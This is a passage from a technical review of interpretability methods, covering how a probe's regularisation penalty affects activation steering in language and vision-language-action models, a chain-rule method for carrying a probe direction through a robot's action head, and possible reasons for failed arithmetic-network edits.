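Sadeghi and Becker tested these directions on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly. Classification worked best when λ was one to three times the average variance per dimension. Steering, which adds the direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour, worked best when λ was 10 to 316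 times that variance. Choosing λ by classification accuracy would therefore have given too little regularisation for steering.

For truthfulness, adding the best classifier's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding Δμ. For sentiment, the best classifier's direction steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for classification and steering. These tests measured the size of an effect rather than its agreement with an exact prediction, so they are weaker evidence about causal use than the intervention losses above.

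*RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the penalty for its logistic probes by validation accuracy, then uses the probes for steering. It sets the strength of each edit to bring the probe's predicted probability close to 0 or 1, and nearly always succeeds. This does not show that the model's output will change accordingly, as the failed edits on arithmetic networks demonstrated, and *RAPTOR* evaluates the generated text separately.

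Better fitting also can't find a usable direction if none exists. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer to combine six numbers into a target, trying different steps and backtracking from dead ends. For example, it can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. Linear probes could predict whether an attempt would end in a correct answer, with an AUC of about 0.94 near the end. But adding the probes' directions to the model's activations did not consistently improve its reasoning. Neither did adding differences between class averages, or vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. Since the last method doesn't use a probe, poor probe fitting is unlikely to explain the failure.

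### Carrying a direction through the output head

A probe's direction may also fail because the network's next step responds to the activation differently from the probe. A vision-language-action model, for example, receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe on one such model, π₀.₅, could predict how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95. They then moved the activation along the probe's weights to make the task look further along. Probes at later layers didn't detect the change, and the robot's actions didn't become those of a later stage.

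Bhardwaj and colleagues list no weight penalty in their training settings, so faint directions could have contributed to the negative result, but it is also possible that the model does not use progress to choose its actions. They describe the result as narrow, since they tried one direction at one layer with one size of edit.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, obtained a usable direction by accounting for the network's final step. In their model, OpenVLA-OFT, a small MLP called the action head turns the last activations into a sequence of eight movements. Their probe predicts how a given sequence would change a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. The probe can identify which movements would raise the mug, but an edit has to change the activation, so one also needs to know how the action head turns activations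 into movements.

The chain rule combines the two steps. Let z be a shortened form of the activation, s(z) a list of numbers summarising the movements that the head produces from it, and q the probe's weights on those numbers in the current situation. The steering direction is

d = Jᵀq

where J records how much each number in s(z) changes when each entry of z changes. As a toy example, suppose the head produces a single movement, 2z₁ − z₂, and the probe predicts that each unit of movement raises the mug by 3 mm. Then J is (2, −1), and the steering direction is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3).

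Jeong and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot placing two mugs on plates. They compared the fitted direction with several others, including the best local direction they could find by trying small edits in the simulator. The table gives the median difference, in millimetres, between the largest forward and backward pushes.

| Direction | White mug's height | White mug's approach to its plate |
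|---|---|---|
| Best local direction from the simulator | +12.9 | +12.3 |
| Probe carried through the action head | +12.9 | +11.9 |
| Same probe without the head | +2.1 | +7.6 |
| Probe for the current value | −2.2 | −11.3 |
| Random | −0.6 | −1.8 |

Edits along the carried direction gave a steady increase in 138 of 140 situations across seven quantities. The direction's median cosine similarity with the simulator's direction was at least 0.98 for every quantity. Edits along the direction from the ordinary probe, which is fitted to the current value, often moved the mug the wrong way. All the edits stayed within the 32 strongest principal directions, so weaker directions can't explain that failure.

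Still, this method uses the head to work out which edit will produce a wanted outcome, which is a different problem from finding an intermediate value. Getting that outcome therefore doesn't show that the network computes the mug's height and bases its actions on it. HDMI, which edits activations to favour a chosen word, has the same limitation.

### Choosing the penalty in practice

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work. This requires a task where the researcher knows the correct output after an intervention. The researcher fits ridge probes with a range of λ values, uses each to edit activations, and keeps the probe with the lowest intervention loss. The researcher should also report the loss without any intervention, because a probe that doesn't improve on it has not found a usable direction.

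It is safer to choose λ on some pairs of inputs and test it on others, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they compared their best steering direction with Δμ. Researchers should do the same for each rival hypothesis. In the arithmetic network, they would choose a penalty separately for a² and for a + b, then check whether edits on new problems produce the answers that each hypothesis implies. Choosing a single number from intervention results gives the method far less freedom than DAS has, but the network's outputs still influence the probe.

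Most studies of language have no exact predictions, so they have no intervention loss to minimise. Held-out accuracy can still reveal some bad probes, as it did on birth years. Checking the variance along the probe's direction takes little work and would have raised suspicion in both of Emneby and colleagues' tests.

### Could faint directions explain the failed arithmetic edits?

Faint directions might also explain why counterfactual embeddings failed on the arithmetic networks, though nobody has tested this inference. Lepori and colleagues report no weight penalty, and the edits follow the probe's weights. If those weights lay mostly along faint directions, an edit could make the probe output a new square without changing the square that the MLP block reads.

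In the two-direction example, the smallest edit that raises the unregularised probe's reading by 1 moves the strong coordinate by 0.0025 and the faint one by 0.1. The first change is negligible, but the second is ten standard deviations, which could take the activation outside its normal range.

The main difficulty is that the failures look different. Edits through unregularised probes left the output almost unchanged in both of Emneby and colleagues' tests, whereas the arithmetic networks stopped giving their original answers. Faint directions could explain why the implied answer didn't appear, but something else, such as overly large steps, would probably have to explain why the original answer was lost. A ridge penalty might not prevent that loss. In the example, raising the ridge probe's reading by 1 moves the strong coordinate by about 4.1, as intended, but also moves the faint one by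 0.17, further outside its range than before.

How the probes were trained is another reason for doubt. The weight formula describes an exact least-squares solution, while Lepori and colleagues trained softmax probes for 100 epochs. Gradient descent fits weights slowly along faint directions, so stopping early can act like a penalty. In the example, 100 steps of plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, would bring the strong weight to 0.25 but the faint one only to about 0.01, almost the same as the ridge solution. Adam could fit the faint weight much faster, but Lepori and colleagues don't say which optimiser they used for the probes.

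The closest existing evidence comes from the dropout probes that Tucker and colleagues used on BERT. Like ridge probes, these decoded less accurately but guided edits better. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to redundant copies of the information. Their explanation may overlap with the one based on faint directions, because the difference between two nearly identical copies is itself a faint direction.

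A direct test would be to refit the arithmetic probes with a range of penalties, measure the variance of the activations along their weights, and repeat the edits with small steps. If low-variance directions were the cause, stronger penalties should make edits to a² and b² produce the implied answers more often, while edits to a + b and a − b should still fail.
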